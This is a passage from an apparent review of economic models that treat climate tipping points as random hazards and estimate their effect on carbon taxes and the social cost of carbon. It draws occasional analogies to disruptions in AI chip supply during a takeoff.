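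*Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction* (Cai, Lenton and Lontzek, 2016) puts the medium path at 2.5 °C in 2100 and 3 °C in 2200. If the temperature rises in a straight line between these points, the warming over the two centuries adds up to 400 degree-years. Dividing the hazard of 1.02 by 400 gives 0.0025, the value in the model.

Lontzek and colleagues repeated the exercise for the other scenarios. The average expert's answers imply a λ of about 0.003 under low warming and 0.0025 under high warming. The similarity of λ across the three scenarios is the best evidence that the hazard rises in proportion to warming, since a very different relationship would have produced different values. The experts differed more from one another than their averages did across scenarios, with optimistic and pessimistic values of 0.001 and 0.0053 under low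 warming.

A cumulative probability for 2200 also doesn't show where the risk comes from. An expert who believes in a fixed but unknown threshold and one who believes in a persistent yearly hazard could give the same number. Lontzek and colleagues acknowledge that some of the experts may have had thresholds in mind, and they point out that the two views are compatible as long as the temperature keeps rising. But the views imply different benefits from stopping the warming, and that benefit is the main thing a planner wants to know.

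Survey results can also depend on which experts answer. Lontzek and colleagues discuss an older survey in which Nordhaus asked experts for the chance of a permanent 25 percent loss of world output if warming reached 3 °C by 2090. The average answer was 4.8 percent. The three natural scientists averaged 12.3 percent, about thirty times the 0.4 percent average of the eight economists from outside environmental economics.

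### What one possible event does to the carbon tax

The planner in the 2015 article has the same preferences as in the 2007 version of DICE. Without tipping, the best carbon tax in 2005 is $36.70 per ton of carbon, or about $10 per ton of carbon dioxide. The possibility of a single event that costs 10 percent of output over 50 years raises the tax by about half, to $55.60 per ton of carbon. Under the best policy, the chance that the event has begun is about 2.5 percent by 2050, 13.5 percent by 2100 and 48 percent by 2200. The earliest it begins in any of the 10,000 runs is 2022.

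The extra tax delays tipping by about 20 years on average, from 2214 to 2234, so it does more to postpone tipping than to prevent it. Across the cases Lontzek and colleagues tried, each additional dollar of tax per ton of carbon goes with about one more year of delay.

The extra tax that tipping adds also grows slowly, about doubling from $19 to $38 by 2100. The tax without tipping rises nearly fivefold over the same period, to $173, because it responds to damage that grows with warming and output. These are averages over all runs, including those where the event has already begun and the extra tax has mostly disappeared, but there are too few such runs in 2100 to explain much of the difference.

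Lontzek and colleagues compare the extra tax to an insurance premium. Cutting emissions raises expected future output and also makes it less variable, and a risk-averse planner values both. Cai and colleagues (2017) measured this effect by calculating the discount rate that makes the present value of the expected damage from an extra ton equal the SCC. In runs where nobody cuts emissions, the rate is 3.7 percent a year without tipping and 2.4 percent with it, while the return on capital stays near 2.7 percent. The planner therefore accepts a lower return on preventing tipping than on investing in capital.

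### Transition time

The 2015 article tests 32 combinations of hazard, final loss and transition time. The hazard parameter λ is either 0.0025 or 0.0045, the final loss ranges from 2.5 to 20 percent of output, and the transition time ranges from 5 to 500 years. Doubling the final loss roughly doubles the extra tax, while a longer transition reduces it considerably. A fast, severe event more than triples the total tax.

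A simple calculation shows why transition time matters so much. Suppose a loss builds up evenly over τ years and then lasts forever, and suppose the planner discounts future shares of output at a net rate r. Compared with the same loss arriving at once, its present value is smaller by the factor

(1 − e^(−rτ)) / (rτ)

With r at 3 percent a year, an illustrative figure, the factor is as follows:

| Transition time | Present value relative to an immediate loss | Immediate loss equivalent to an eventual loss of 10% |
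|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 93% | 9.3% |
| 50 years | 52% | 5.2% |
| 100 years | 32% | 3.2% |
| 500 years | 7% | 0.7% |

By this measure, a loss of 2.5 percent that takes 5 years is worse than a loss of 25 percent that takes 500 years. Cai and colleagues compare the two in the full model in their 2016 article and report that the small, fast event has a much larger effect on today's SCC. Models that impose the whole loss at once therefore overstate the tax for slow events such as the melting of Greenland's ice sheet.

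The 2017 paper reports results for a case with a final loss of 10 percent, λ at 0.0025 and a planner more willing to invest for the future than the one in DICE. In that case, the SCC in 2005 is $94 per ton of carbon without tipping, $195 if the transition takes 200 years on average, and $349 if it takes 5 years. If the final loss is uncertain but has the same average, the last figure rises to $413.

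Policy may affect how long a transition takes. In one test for the 2016 article, Cai and colleagues assumed that damage builds up faster in a hotter world, which ice-sheet models support. A planner can then slow the damage even after tipping has been triggered. When they applied this assumption to all five tipping events, the SCC fell from $116 to $94 per ton of carbon dioxide.

### Why a steeper damage curve gives different answers

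Some economists have tried to represent tipping points without randomness by making the smooth damage curve in DICE steeper. Lontzek and colleagues tested this by raising the exponent on temperature from 2 to 4 and 6. The steeper curves raise the carbon tax, but the extra tax grows faster than the original tax, whereas the extra tax from a random tipping event grows more slowly.

The reason is that the harm comes at different times in each model. Between 1.5 °C and 3 °C, damage that rises with the fourth power of temperature increases 16-fold, and damage that rises with the sixth power increases 64-fold, while the hazard in DSICE increases only fourfold. A steep damage curve puts nearly all the additional harm in the hottest and most distant years, so the planner can leave most of the effort until later. With a random event, a modest share of the risk falls within the next few decades and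 the event could also happen in any later year, so the planner has reason to act early and keep acting.

A smooth curve, however steep, also leaves out when the event happens. A takeoff modeller who accounted for war by slightly lowering the yearly growth of computing would have the same problem. The average loss might be right, but no run of the model would contain a year in which the supply of chips collapsed.

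### Epstein–Zin preferences

The 2016 article changes the planner as well as the climate. In DICE, one parameter determines two attitudes: how much the planner dislikes inequality between richer and poorer years, and how much the planner dislikes gambles. A person could easily hold one attitude strongly and the other weakly. Epstein–Zin preferences, which take their name from the economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin, use a separate parameter for each. Leaving out population, one can write them as

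U = { (1 − β) c^(1−1/ψ) + β [E(U₊^(1−γ))]^((1−1/ψ)/(1−γ)) }^(1/(1−1/ψ))

U is welfare from this year on, c is this year's consumption per person, U₊ is welfare from next year on, and β is the discount factor. The expression with E converts the uncertain U₊ into a certain amount that the planner would consider equally good, which depends on γ, the aversion to risk. The outer expression combines that amount with this year's consumption. How readily the planner trades one for the other depends on ψ, the intertemporal elasticity of substitution. If γ equals 1/ψ, the planner has the same preferences as in DICE.

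Suppose next year's welfare will be either 100 or 50, with equal chances. The 2013 version of DICE, on which the 2016 article builds, sets γ at 1.45, and its planner would accept as little as a guaranteed 69 instead of the gamble. Cai and colleagues set γ at 3.066, which lowers the guaranteed amount moderately, to 63.

The other parameter, ψ, has a larger effect. In DICE it is 1/1.45, or 0.69, which makes the planner reluctant to take consumption from people today to give to their richer descendants. Cai and colleagues reduce this reluctance by raising ψ to 1.5, which lowers the discount rate whether or not the model includes tipping or risk. In a standard formula, the discount rate is pure impatience plus the growth rate of consumption divided by ψ. With impatience of 1.5 percent and growth of 2 percent, the rate falls from 4.4 to 2.8 percent, so a dollar of damage a hundred years from now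 counts for 6 cents today instead of 1.

Cai and colleagues base their parameter values on financial markets. Investors demand a much higher return on shares than on safe bonds, and DICE-type preferences do not easily explain such a large premium. An estimate from stockholders' behavior also puts ψ above 1.

### Five tipping events that affect one another

The 2016 article replaces the single generic event of the 2015 article with the five events from the survey, each with its own hazard, transition time and final damage. Cai and colleagues derived each λ using the method described above.

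| Tipping event | Experts' probability by 2200, medium warming | Hazard per year, per degree above 1 °C | Transition time | Final loss of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic circulation | 22% | 0.063% | 50 years | 15% |
| Greenland ice sheet | 52% | 0.188% | 1,500 years | 10% |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 34% | 0.104% | 500 years | 5% |
| Amazon rainforest | 48% | 0.163% | 50 years | 5% |
| El Niño | 19% | 0.053% | 50 years | 10% |

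Adding up the survey's separate answers for the five events gives a hazard of 0.57 percent a year per degree. This is more than twice the 0.25 percent that the 2015 article inferred from the same survey for the risk that at least one of these events would occur. Any hazard that comes from a survey therefore needs an error margin at least as large as the gap between these two estimates.

Cai and colleagues call the damage figures the most debatable part of the model. Some are based on physical reasoning. For example, they assign Greenland twice the damage of West Antarctica because it holds about twice as much potential sea-level rise as the vulnerable part of West Antarctica. Earlier studies had loosely associated a collapse of the Atlantic circulation with a loss of 25 to 30 percent of output, but Cai and colleagues chose 15 percent to keep the total for all five events, which is 38 percent,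 from becoming implausibly large. Because the events are unlikely and slow, the expected loss is only 0.5 percent of output in 2100 and 1.9 percent in 2200.

The events interact through their hazards. If b is the original λ of an event, its value after others have tipped is

λ = b (1 + sum of f over the events that have already tipped)

where f measures how strongly each earlier event affects this one. The experts' answers give an f of 1.62 for the effect of Greenland on the Atlantic circulation, since meltwater from the ice sheet weakens the current. Once Greenland has tipped, the hazard of an Atlantic collapse is therefore 2.62 times as high, or 0.165 percent a year per degree. A change in El Niño triples the hazard for the Amazon. Some effects are negative. A collapse of the Atlantic circulation lowers the hazard for Greenland by about a quarter, so the order of events matters.

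With these additions, the model has ten continuous variables and five switches, and solving it for a single set of parameters took about three hours on 10,560 processor cores. *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* (2024) models four interacting events without a yearly hazard. For each temperature path, its model runs with 11,000 combinations of thresholds, timescales and interaction strengths, and the tipping risk is the percentage of runs in which at least one element tips. In Cai's terms, this is parameter uncertainty. It works for estimating the risk on a given path, but modelling a planner who must respond to surprises requires something closer to DSICE.

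### How much of the increase comes from tipping

With all five events and the new preferences, the SCC in 2010 rises from $15 to $116 per ton of carbon dioxide. The planner immediately cuts emissions by 56 percent instead of 18 percent and eliminates them by 2050. Warming levels off at around 1.4 °C, and the chance that at least one event begins by 2100 is 11 percent, compared with 46 percent on the temperature path of the model without tipping.

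Nobody could really cut emissions by more than half in a single year. Cai and colleagues point this out themselves and add that the model makes emission cuts too cheap and lets the ocean absorb too much carbon. The temperature path is therefore less reliable than the comparison between versions of the model:

| SCC in 2010, per ton of carbon dioxide | No tipping | Five tipping events |
|---|---|---|
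| DICE preferences | $15 | $28 |
| Epstein–Zin preferences | $36 | $116 |

Changing the preferences first multiplies the SCC by 2.4, and adding the tipping events then multiplies it by 3.2. In the opposite order, adding tipping multiplies it by 1.9 and changing the preferences multiplies it by 4.1. Of the $101 total increase, tipping alone accounts for $13 and the preferences alone for $21. The remaining $67 appears only when both are present, because tipping damage comes late and matters much more to a planner who discounts the future less.

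Risk aversion plays a small part in this. Cai and colleagues ran a version in which ψ is 1.5 but γ is only 1/1.5, so the planner cares more about the future without being especially risk-averse, and the SCC was $104. Raising γ to its standard value added $12, for a total of $116. A much higher γ of 10 would bring the SCC to $146.

Varying the transition times by a factor of five in either direction, together with the damage, gives the following range:

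| SCC in 2010, per ton of carbon dioxide | Low damage | Standard damage | High damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short transitions | $94 | $145 | $166 |
| Standard transitions | $77 | $116 | $145 |
| Long transitions | $50 | $62 | $75 |

Even the lowest figure is above the $36 the planner would choose without tipping. Slow transitions reduce the SCC more than low damage does.

### Why the SCC usually falls after tipping

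In DSICE, the SCC usually drops when tipping is triggered, even though nearly all of the damage is still to come. Before the trigger, part of the SCC comes from the marginal hazard effect, which is the increase in the chance of tipping from an extra ton of emissions. After the trigger, cutting emissions can no longer prevent tipping, so that part of the SCC disappears at once.

When there are several possible tipping events, one can make it more valuable to prevent another. Cai and colleagues follow a simulated history in which four of the five events begin before 2200. Greenland tips first, and the SCC rises sharply. The planner can no longer save the ice sheet, but the damage from losing it takes 1,500 years to build up and, at the 3 percent rate used above, is equivalent to an immediate loss of only 0.2 percent of output. The Atlantic circulation is now much more likely to collapse, which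 would be equivalent to an immediate loss of nearly 8 percent, so preventing that collapse becomes the main purpose of cutting emissions.

Then the Atlantic circulation collapses anyway, and the SCC drops steeply. El Niño changes next, which raises the SCC slightly because the Amazon is now more likely to die back. When it does, the SCC falls by half, since only West Antarctica is left to protect. In a comparison run without interactions, the SCC simply falls after tipping.

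The planner keeps cutting emissions after the first tipping event, because warming still causes smooth damage and the other events could still happen. Even if the Atlantic circulation tips first, which produces the lowest SCC of any single event this century, the SCC stays above $110 and the planner still prevents more than 60 percent of emissions.

The fall also depends on what tipping does in the model. In DSICE, tipping removes a share of output but does not increase the warming caused by the next ton of carbon dioxide. In the draft of their study of three tipping points, Lemoine and Traeger note that policy becomes stricter after a threshold is crossed. Their events change the climate or the damage curve in ways that can make a further ton more harmful. Anyone adding a shock to a model therefore has to decide whether it removes something once or changes the effect of everything that comes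 later.

### The gap with Lemoine and Traeger

Lemoine and Traeger's three tipping points only about double the best carbon tax, and in their draft warming still peaks just below 3 °C. In DSICE, the tax rises eightfold. Cai and colleagues attribute the difference to the way they specify tipping points and to the planner's preferences.

Their own sensitivity test suggests that the preferences explain most of it. With DICE preferences, the five events in DSICE multiply the SCC by 1.9. Lemoine and Traeger, who also use those preferences, get almost exactly the same factor. Some of this agreement must be luck, because the two studies use different hazards, different kinds of damage and different versions of DICE. Lemoine and Traeger also start from a lower tax, partly because they removed an allowance for catastrophes Nordhaus had built into the smooth damage curve, so tipping adds about $5 in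 their model and $13 in DSICE. Still, the comparison gives little support to the idea that realistic tipping points alone justify an eightfold increase.

The two studies also agree that interactions between tipping points have little effect on today's carbon price. In Lemoine and Traeger's draft, the three tipping points together add 5 percent more to the 2015 tax than the sum of their separate effects, and 30 percent more to the 2050 tax. In DSICE, interactions raise the SCC from $109 to $116, which makes the part due to tipping about a tenth larger. The average effect today is small because few histories contain more than one event, but interactions can dominate a particular history, as the Greenland example shows.

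The remaining dispute is mainly over the right value of ψ, which depends on how much people today should give up for a richer future. Cai and colleagues say that financial data favor a value above 1. In his 2025 review, Cai also cites a survey of experts on discounting whose median answer corresponds to a ψ of exactly 1, between the 0.69 of DICE and the 1.5 of DSICE. The choice matters a great deal for a carbon tax but much less for a forecast, because the probability of an event on a given temperature path depends only on the hazard.

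## Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw: sudden losses of capital and damage that can be repaired

People can rebuild a bombed factory, whereas a tipping event in DSICE is irreversible. The climate work closest to the factory case is by van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw. *Climate Tipping and Economic Growth* (2015) works out how a planner should prepare for a sudden, permanent fall in productivity. The version published in 2018 also allows for a delay before the loss takes full effect. *Pricing Carbon and Adjusting Capital to Fend off Climate Catastrophes* (2018) compares the productivity loss with three other events, including the destruction of a fifth of the world's capital.

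### Two responses to one risk

The model is simpler than DICE. The world makes a single good from capital K, fossil fuel and renewable energy, with a constant population and no technical progress. Half of the carbon from fuel stays in the air, where it adds to a stock P that decays by 0.3 percent a year. At a random time, productivity falls by a known percentage and never recovers. This fall happens only once, and its hazard h(P) rises with the carbon stock.

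V₀ and V₁ again stand for the planner's best achievable welfare before and after the event, as in Lemoine and Traeger's model. With ρ for the planner's impatience and u(C) for the welfare from consumption, V₀ satisfies

ρV₀ = max { u(C) − h(P)(V₀ − V₁) + (∂V₀/∂K)(dK/dt) + (∂V₀/∂P)(dP/dt) }

The event enters the equation only through the second term, the hazard multiplied by the loss of welfare. Differentiating the equation with respect to capital gives a rule for saving, and differentiating it with respect to carbon gives a tax.

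The saving rule is

growth rate of consumption = ψ(r + θ − ρ)

θ = h(P) [u′(C₁) / u′(C₀) − 1]

Here r is the return on capital after wear and tear, and ψ is the intertemporal elasticity of substitution from the previous section. C₀ and C₁ are consumption just before and just after the event, and u′ is the value of a little more consumption. Without the risk, θ would be zero and the equation would be the standard rule of growth theory. The risk adds a reason to build capital, because people would suddenly be poorer after the event and would value what the capital produces more. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw call the expected gain from this, θ, the precautionary return. The planner keeps adding capital until r has fallen to ρ − θ, and the extra capital softens the drop in consumption when the event comes.

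The carbon tax, in the long run and without any other climate damage, is

τ = κ h′(P) (V₀ − V₁) / { [ρ + δ + h(P)] u′(C₀) }

A ton of emissions leaves κ tons in the air, and each of those raises the hazard by h′(P), the marginal hazard. Each unit of added hazard lowers the planner's expected welfare by V₀ − V₁. This loss shrinks over time because the carbon decays at the rate δ, the planner discounts at the rate ρ, and the event, which occurs at the rate h, may already have happened. Dividing the loss by u′(C₀) converts it from welfare into money.

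If the hazard is constant, h′ is zero and so is the tax, however likely or damaging the event is. Extra saving is then the only useful response. The same reasoning applies to a war over AI chips. There is a case for taxing or slowing whatever raises AI capability if growing capability makes the war more likely. But slowing AI would not prevent a war that arose from an unrelated dispute, and only preparation would help.

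### How much capital and how high a tax

Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw calibrate the model to the world economy of 2010, with output of $63 trillion and capital of $200 trillion. Impatience is 1.4 percent a year, capital wears out at 5 percent a year, and ψ is 0.5. The hazard is 2.5 percent a year at the 2010 carbon stock of 826 billion tons and 6.7 percent at twice that stock. They try two curves through these points:

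linear: h = 0.025 + 5.04 × 10⁻⁵ (P − 826)

quadratic: h = 0.025 + 6.11 × 10⁻⁸ (P − 826)²

These numbers are illustrative and very high. If the stock doubled over fifty years and the hazard rose linearly, the chance of the event in those fifty years would be 91 percent. Under their temperature formula, the 2010 stock corresponds to about 1.4 °C of warming. At that temperature, the hazard in the 2015 version of DSICE would be 0.1 percent a year, a twenty-fifth of theirs.

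The next table shows the levels the economy approaches as long as the event has not happened. The event is a 20 percent fall in productivity, and there is no other climate damage.

| | Planner ignores the risk | Constant hazard | Linear hazard | Quadratic hazard | After the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital (trillion dollars) | 392 | 472 | 530 | 486 | 276 |
| Carbon in the air (billion tons) | 1,731 | 1,838 | 1,623 | 1,281 | 1,218 |
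| Hazard per year | – | 2.5% | 6.5% | 3.8% | – |
| Precautionary return per year | 0 | 0.76% | 1.24% | 0.99% | 0 |
| Carbon tax (dollars per ton of carbon dioxide) | 0 | 0 | 22 | 57 | 0 |

Under the constant hazard, the planner holds a fifth more capital than one who ignores the risk. The precautionary return implies that consumption drops by about 12 percent when the event strikes, although it later falls by 30 percent as the capital wears away. Under the linear hazard, the planner adds so much capital that its net return falls to 0.16 percent a year, and consumption initially drops by only about 8 percent.

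More capital also burns more fuel. Under the constant hazard, carbon in the air ends up 6 percent higher than if the planner had ignored the risk. The extra carbon does no harm in this case. But when the hazard depends on carbon, saving for the event also makes it more likely, and part of the tax offsets this effect.

The quadratic curve produces a tax two and a half times as high as the linear one, even though the marginal hazards at the two long-run carbon stocks differ by only a tenth. The level of the hazard explains most of the gap. When the event is likely to come soon anyway, preventing a ton of emissions delays it less, and the world before the event is worth less because it will not last. For the same reason, halving the quadratic hazard at every carbon stock slightly raises the tax, from $71 to $73 in a version of the model with gradual climate damage. It also cuts the precautionary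 return from 0.90 to 0.56 percent, so the planner saves less to prepare for the event.

In that version, the $71 has three parts. The largest, $52, is for lowering the chance of the event and corresponds to Lemoine and Traeger's marginal hazard effect. About $6 is for the gradual damage a ton does before the event, and $14 is for the gradual damage afterward. A planner who ignored the event would set a tax of $15.

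### Four kinds of shock

Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw then replace the productivity loss with other events but keep the gradual damage and the quadratic hazard. Without any event, the planner would hold $378 trillion of capital and tax carbon dioxide at $15.40 per ton.

| What changes at the event | Does the economy return to its old path? | Capital held beforehand (trillion dollars) | Precautionary return per year | Carbon tax beforehand |
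|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity falls by 20% | No | 465 | 0.90% | $71.20 |
| Climate sensitivity rises from 3 to 4 °C | No | 382 | 0.05% | $26.50 |
| Carbon in the air rises by 20% | Yes, as the carbon decays | 381 | 0.03% | $16.90 |
| A fifth of all capital disappears | Yes, as people rebuild | 433 | 0.57% | $18.50 |

After the productivity loss, each machine produces less, so people keep fewer machines. Capital eventually falls to $271 trillion, and consumption settles 29 percent below the level it would otherwise have reached. Both a high tax and a large reserve of capital make sense before the loss.

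A jump in climate sensitivity reduces output only gradually, as in Lemoine and Traeger's model, so the planner has no sudden fall in consumption to save for. The planner instead raises the carbon tax, mostly because carbon already in the air will do more harm after the jump. A jump in the carbon stock does not change how the climate works, and the planner hardly prepares for it.

The sudden destruction of capital is the closest match to a missile strike on chip plants. Productivity and the way the climate works stay the same, so the best long-run level of capital doesn't change, and people rebuild toward it. With van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's parameters, about 5 percent of the remaining gap closes each year, so half of the loss is recovered after fourteen years. The planner in their model prepares mainly by holding more capital. Only $2.50 of the carbon tax is for lowering the chance of the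 event, compared with $52 when the event is a loss of productivity. The extra capital again raises emissions, and warming ends up at 4.09 °C instead of 4.00 °C.

The tax is $2.50 rather than $52 partly because capital can recover and partly because a 20 percent loss of capital initially reduces output less than a 20 percent loss of productivity. Capital accounts for about three tenths of output, so losing a fifth of it lowers output by only about 7 percent at first. An event would have to destroy about half of all capital to match the immediate effect of the productivity loss.

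Recoverable damage can still take a long time to repair. Fourteen years is short in a climate model, but a takeoff might last five. A loss of chips that disappears from the long-run results could still affect every year that a takeoff forecast covers. How fast people have rebuilt after real disasters is a separate, historical question.

Muttoni (2023), in *How to prepare for and adapt to a climate tipping point*, adds a random event to a continuous-time version of DICE, and one of the possible events is the destruction of capital. This is a passing shock in the terms used earlier, and she says it is not technically a tipping point because it does not change the system irreversibly.

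### Extra machines are also at risk

If an event destroys a fifth of all capital, it presumably also destroys a fifth of whatever the planner added as a precaution. Muttoni's equations include the share of capital that survives, and she points out that capital is worth less beforehand if people know that part of it will be lost. With ω for the share destroyed, the precautionary return becomes

θ = h(P) [(1 − ω) u′(C₁) / u′(C₀) − 1]

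With ω at 0.2 and ψ at 0.5, the precautionary return θ is positive only if consumption drops by more than 10.6 percent at the event. Under van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's parameters, a planner who lost a fifth of the usual $378 trillion of capital would cut consumption by about 9 percent. θ would then be slightly negative, and the case for extra saving would disappear.

Their figure of 0.57 percent seems to leave out the survival factor, since the original formula for θ reproduces it closely and the corrected one does not. The figure would be right for a loss that stays the same size when the planner builds more. The result therefore depends on whether added capital is exposed to the same shock, which matters a great deal for hardware. Building a second chip plant next to the first increases the possible loss, because the same missiles could hit both. The original formula applies to chips stored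 in a warehouse on another continent, since they are not exposed to those missiles.

Whether extra saving is justified also depends on the planner's preferences. With logarithmic utility (ψ = 1), consumption would have to fall by more than the full 20 percent to justify it. Consumption cannot fall that far in this model, because people still have their labor and can run down the remaining capital for a while.

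### When extra saving vanishes or changes sign

The precautionary return depends on a sudden drop in consumption, even when the shock destroys no capital. A planner who minds uneven consumption less, which a higher ψ represents, saves less. When van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw raise ψ from 0.5 to 0.8 in the quadratic case without gradual damage, the precautionary return falls from 0.99 to 0.57 percent and capital falls from $486 trillion to $436 trillion. The carbon tax falls by only about a tenth, from $57 to $51. In this test, a higher ψ also means less aversion to risk. *Climate tipping and economic growth* models aversion to risk and aversion to uneven consumption separately, as DSICE does.

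*Climate tipping and economic growth* reports that if the loss takes long enough to arrive, on average, the planner should save less before the event, not more, than if there were no risk. Consumption then jumps up when the event is triggered. A likely reason is that the carbon tax can no longer prevent the event, so energy becomes cheaper at once, while most of the loss is still decades away. Slow damage does not always have this effect, however, since Cai and colleagues found a precautionary build-up of capital in DSICE.

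At the other extreme, the event destroys everything of value, so V₁ is zero, a saved machine is worthless afterward, and θ equals −h. The hazard adds to the planner's impatience, so the planner consumes more and saves less than without the risk. A chip stockpile makes sense only if its owner expects to be able to use it after the war.

Finally, extra capital uses extra fuel, which adds carbon and makes the event more likely. If the hazard rises very steeply with carbon, this effect can outweigh the motive to save, and the planner may hold less capital than one who ignores the risk. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw mention this possibility, but it does not arise under either of their hazard curves.

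### Lower emissions before the shift than after it

De Zeeuw and Zemel show in *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control* that the planner can be stricter before the climate becomes more dangerous than afterwards. Their model has no capital. Emissions bring benefits and add to a stock of pollution P, which causes damage of γP²/2 a year. At a random time the coefficient γ jumps permanently from γ₁ to a higher value γ₂.

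Under a constant hazard, the best long-run pollution stock before the shift lies between two levels: the one that would be best if no shift could happen, and the lower one, P̂, that is best after the shift. If pollution raises the hazard, the planner goes lower, and if

h′(P̂) > 2[ρ + h(P̂)] / P̂

the best stock before the shift is even below P̂.

To see why, suppose that the shift has not happened and the stock is at P̂. One more unit of pollution then does (γ₂ − γ₁)P̂ less harm a year than it would after the shift, but it also raises the hazard by h′. The shift would add damage of (γ₂ − γ₁)P̂²/2 a year. The planner discounts this damage and allows for the chance that the shift would have come anyway, so its present value is the yearly amount divided by ρ + h. The condition holds when the expected loss from the higher hazard, which is h′ times that present value, exceeds the (γ₂ − γ₁)P̂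 reduction in harm.

This condition is hard to meet. If the hazard is proportional to the nth power of the stock, n must be greater than 2(1 + ρ/h), which is 3 when impatience (ρ) is 1.4 percent and the hazard (h) is 2.8 percent. In van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's growth model, which has different damage and other reasons to emit, the carbon stock is slightly higher before the productivity loss than after it. Under the quadratic hazard with gradual damage, it is 1,161 billion tons before and 1,107 after.

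De Zeeuw and Zemel also compare two ways of modelling a total disaster. If γ₂ becomes extremely large, the best pollution stock before the shift approaches zero. If the disaster instead ends all economic activity, with a value of zero afterward, a planner facing a constant hazard pollutes more than one facing no risk. The planner does so because pollution doesn't make the aftermath worse and there is less future to protect. Anyone modelling a catastrophe therefore has to specify what conditions are like afterward, because the best policy can depend more on them than on the catastrophe's probability.

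### Paying to make the loss smaller

Besides preventing the event or saving for it, a planner can reduce the damage it would do by investing in what van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw call adaptation capital, such as sea walls. A sea wall produces nothing in normal times, so it is worth building only up to the point where its expected benefit, the hazard multiplied by the value of a smaller loss, equals the return on an ordinary machine. A higher hazard justifies more adaptation capital.

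De Zeeuw and Zemel ask when a planner should buy such protection, assuming that the hazard is constant and that the protection works only if bought before the shift. The planner should buy it immediately if it is cheap and never if it is very expensive. At prices in between, the planner should wait until pollution reaches a certain level, because the protection is worth more when pollution is higher, and accept the risk that the shift comes first. The prospect of buying it also leads the planner to pollute more in the meantime.

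## Dietz and colleagues: combining eight tipping points in one model

The losses in the models so far are mostly assumptions, such as a fifth of productivity, 10 percent of output or a doubling of climate sensitivity. Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021), in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, tried to derive the losses from the physics of ice, soil and ocean instead. They found 52 papers that put at least one climate tipping point into an economic model, but only 21 contained even a simplified equation for the tipping point's physics. The rest include Lemoine and Traeger's jump in climate sensitivity and the loss of output in the 2015 version of DSICE, which Dietz and colleagues consider unrealistic and hard to calibrate.

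### Why averaging the published results fails

A standard meta-analysis combines many estimates of one effect, such as results from several trials of the same drug. The papers on tipping points estimate different effects, since one covers permafrost and another the Greenland ice sheet. They also use different economic models, emission scenarios and discount rates. Some report the total cost of an event, and others report the cost of one more ton of emissions. An average of their results would have no clear meaning, and adding them up would ignore how one tipping point affects another. For example, thawing permafrost warms the world, which speeds up the melting of ice sheets.

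Dietz and colleagues instead rebuilt the physical part of each study as a module inside a single model, META, an approach they call "structural meta-analysis". They kept the original equations and parameter values and made additions only where climate science justified them. For example, they gave a probability to an event that the original paper had assumed would happen. All the modules then run with the same emissions, climate and discount rate.

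META calculates global warming from emissions, converts it into warming for each country, and estimates the effect on that country's income. It treats damage from rising seas separately. Emissions follow a preset path, which is an intermediate one in the main case. Unlike DICE and DSICE, META has no social planner, so nobody cuts emissions after a tipping event. Dietz and colleagues calculated the SCC for 10,000 random draws of the uncertain parameters and events.

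### Gradual processes and random events

Some modules describe a gradual process. In the permafrost module, warming thaws frozen soil, which releases carbon dioxide and methane that cause more warming, so there is no single date when the permafrost tips. The Greenland module comes from a 2019 study by Nordhaus, *Economics of the Disintegration of the Greenland Ice Sheet*. In a 2021 talk, Dietz and colleagues used it to show what they mean by physical foundations. Nordhaus wrote a simplified equation for how the ice melts as the world warms, which a modeller can fit to the results of detailed ice-sheet models and then connect to DICE.

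Other modules contain a random event with a state-dependent hazard, as in DSICE. The West Antarctic ice sheet may begin to disintegrate in any year, with a probability that rises with temperature. Once it does, the sea rises slowly. Two runs with identical parameters produce the same emissions from permafrost, but the ice sheet may start to collapse in 2060 in one run and never in the other. A takeoff modeller could likewise use a process module for chip export controls that tighten a little every year and an event module for a blockade.

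The next table shows the SCC in 2020 dollars per ton of carbon dioxide when META includes each tipping point alone and when it includes all eight.

| Tipping point | Type of module | SCC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $52.03 | – |
| Methane hydrates in the seabed | Event | $58.85 | +13.1% |
| Permafrost | Process | $56.41 | +8.4% |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | Event | $53.57 | +2.9% |
| Greenland ice sheet | Process | $52.97 | +1.8% |
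| Indian summer monsoon | Process | $52.70 | +1.3% |
| Amazon rainforest | Event | $52.07 | +0.1% |
| Atlantic circulation | Event | $51.28 | −1.4% |
| Arctic sea ice and land snow | Process | $51.14 | −1.7% |
| All eight | – | $64.80 | +24.5% |

Methane hydrates are ice-like deposits that trap methane in ocean sediments. If they broke down, the methane would add to warming everywhere, as gas from permafrost does. These two tipping points account for most of the increase. The figures for the two ice sheets may be too low, because their modules produce less sea-level rise than the detailed models that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviewed in its fifth assessment.

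Two tipping points lower the SCC. A slowdown of the Atlantic circulation cools some countries, especially in northwestern Europe, and so reduces their damage from warming. The other is the loss of sea ice and snow, which amplifies warming because less sunlight is reflected. Standard estimates of climate sensitivity already include this feedback at a constant strength, but in reality it weakens as less ice remains to melt. Modelling this weakening raises temperatures in the short term and lowers them in the long term, and the long-term effect dominates.

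The total is small compared with earlier models. Tipping raises the SCC by 25 percent in META, whereas it roughly doubles the carbon tax in Lemoine and Traeger's model and the SCC in DSICE with DICE preferences. Much of the difference comes from how damage is calculated in each model. A collapse of the Atlantic circulation eventually costs 15 percent of output in DSICE, while a slowdown is a slight benefit in META because only its effect on temperature counts. META takes its Amazon module from DSICE but includes only the carbon that the dying forest releases, about five years' worth of current fossil-fuel emissions, and leaves out the 5 percent loss of output. Cai and colleagues had to guess at the damage from the whole event. Dietz and colleagues avoided much of this guesswork, but they assigned zero cost to any effect that had not yet been modelled in the literature.

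The separate effects in the table add up to exactly the combined effect, 24.5 percent, because the interactions between tipping points cancel out. The six tipping points that cause net harm have a combined effect of 28.9 percent, while their separate effects add up to 27.6 percent. The two that bring a net benefit also have a larger effect in combination with the others than alone. META includes 44 of the 56 possible links between pairs of tipping points.

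### The average and the worst runs

The increase in the expected SCC is larger than the increase in three quarters of the runs because a few runs with very large increases pull up the average. In the main case, the median increase is 18.8 percent, the 75th percentile is 22.5 percent, and the 99.5th percentile is 132 percent.

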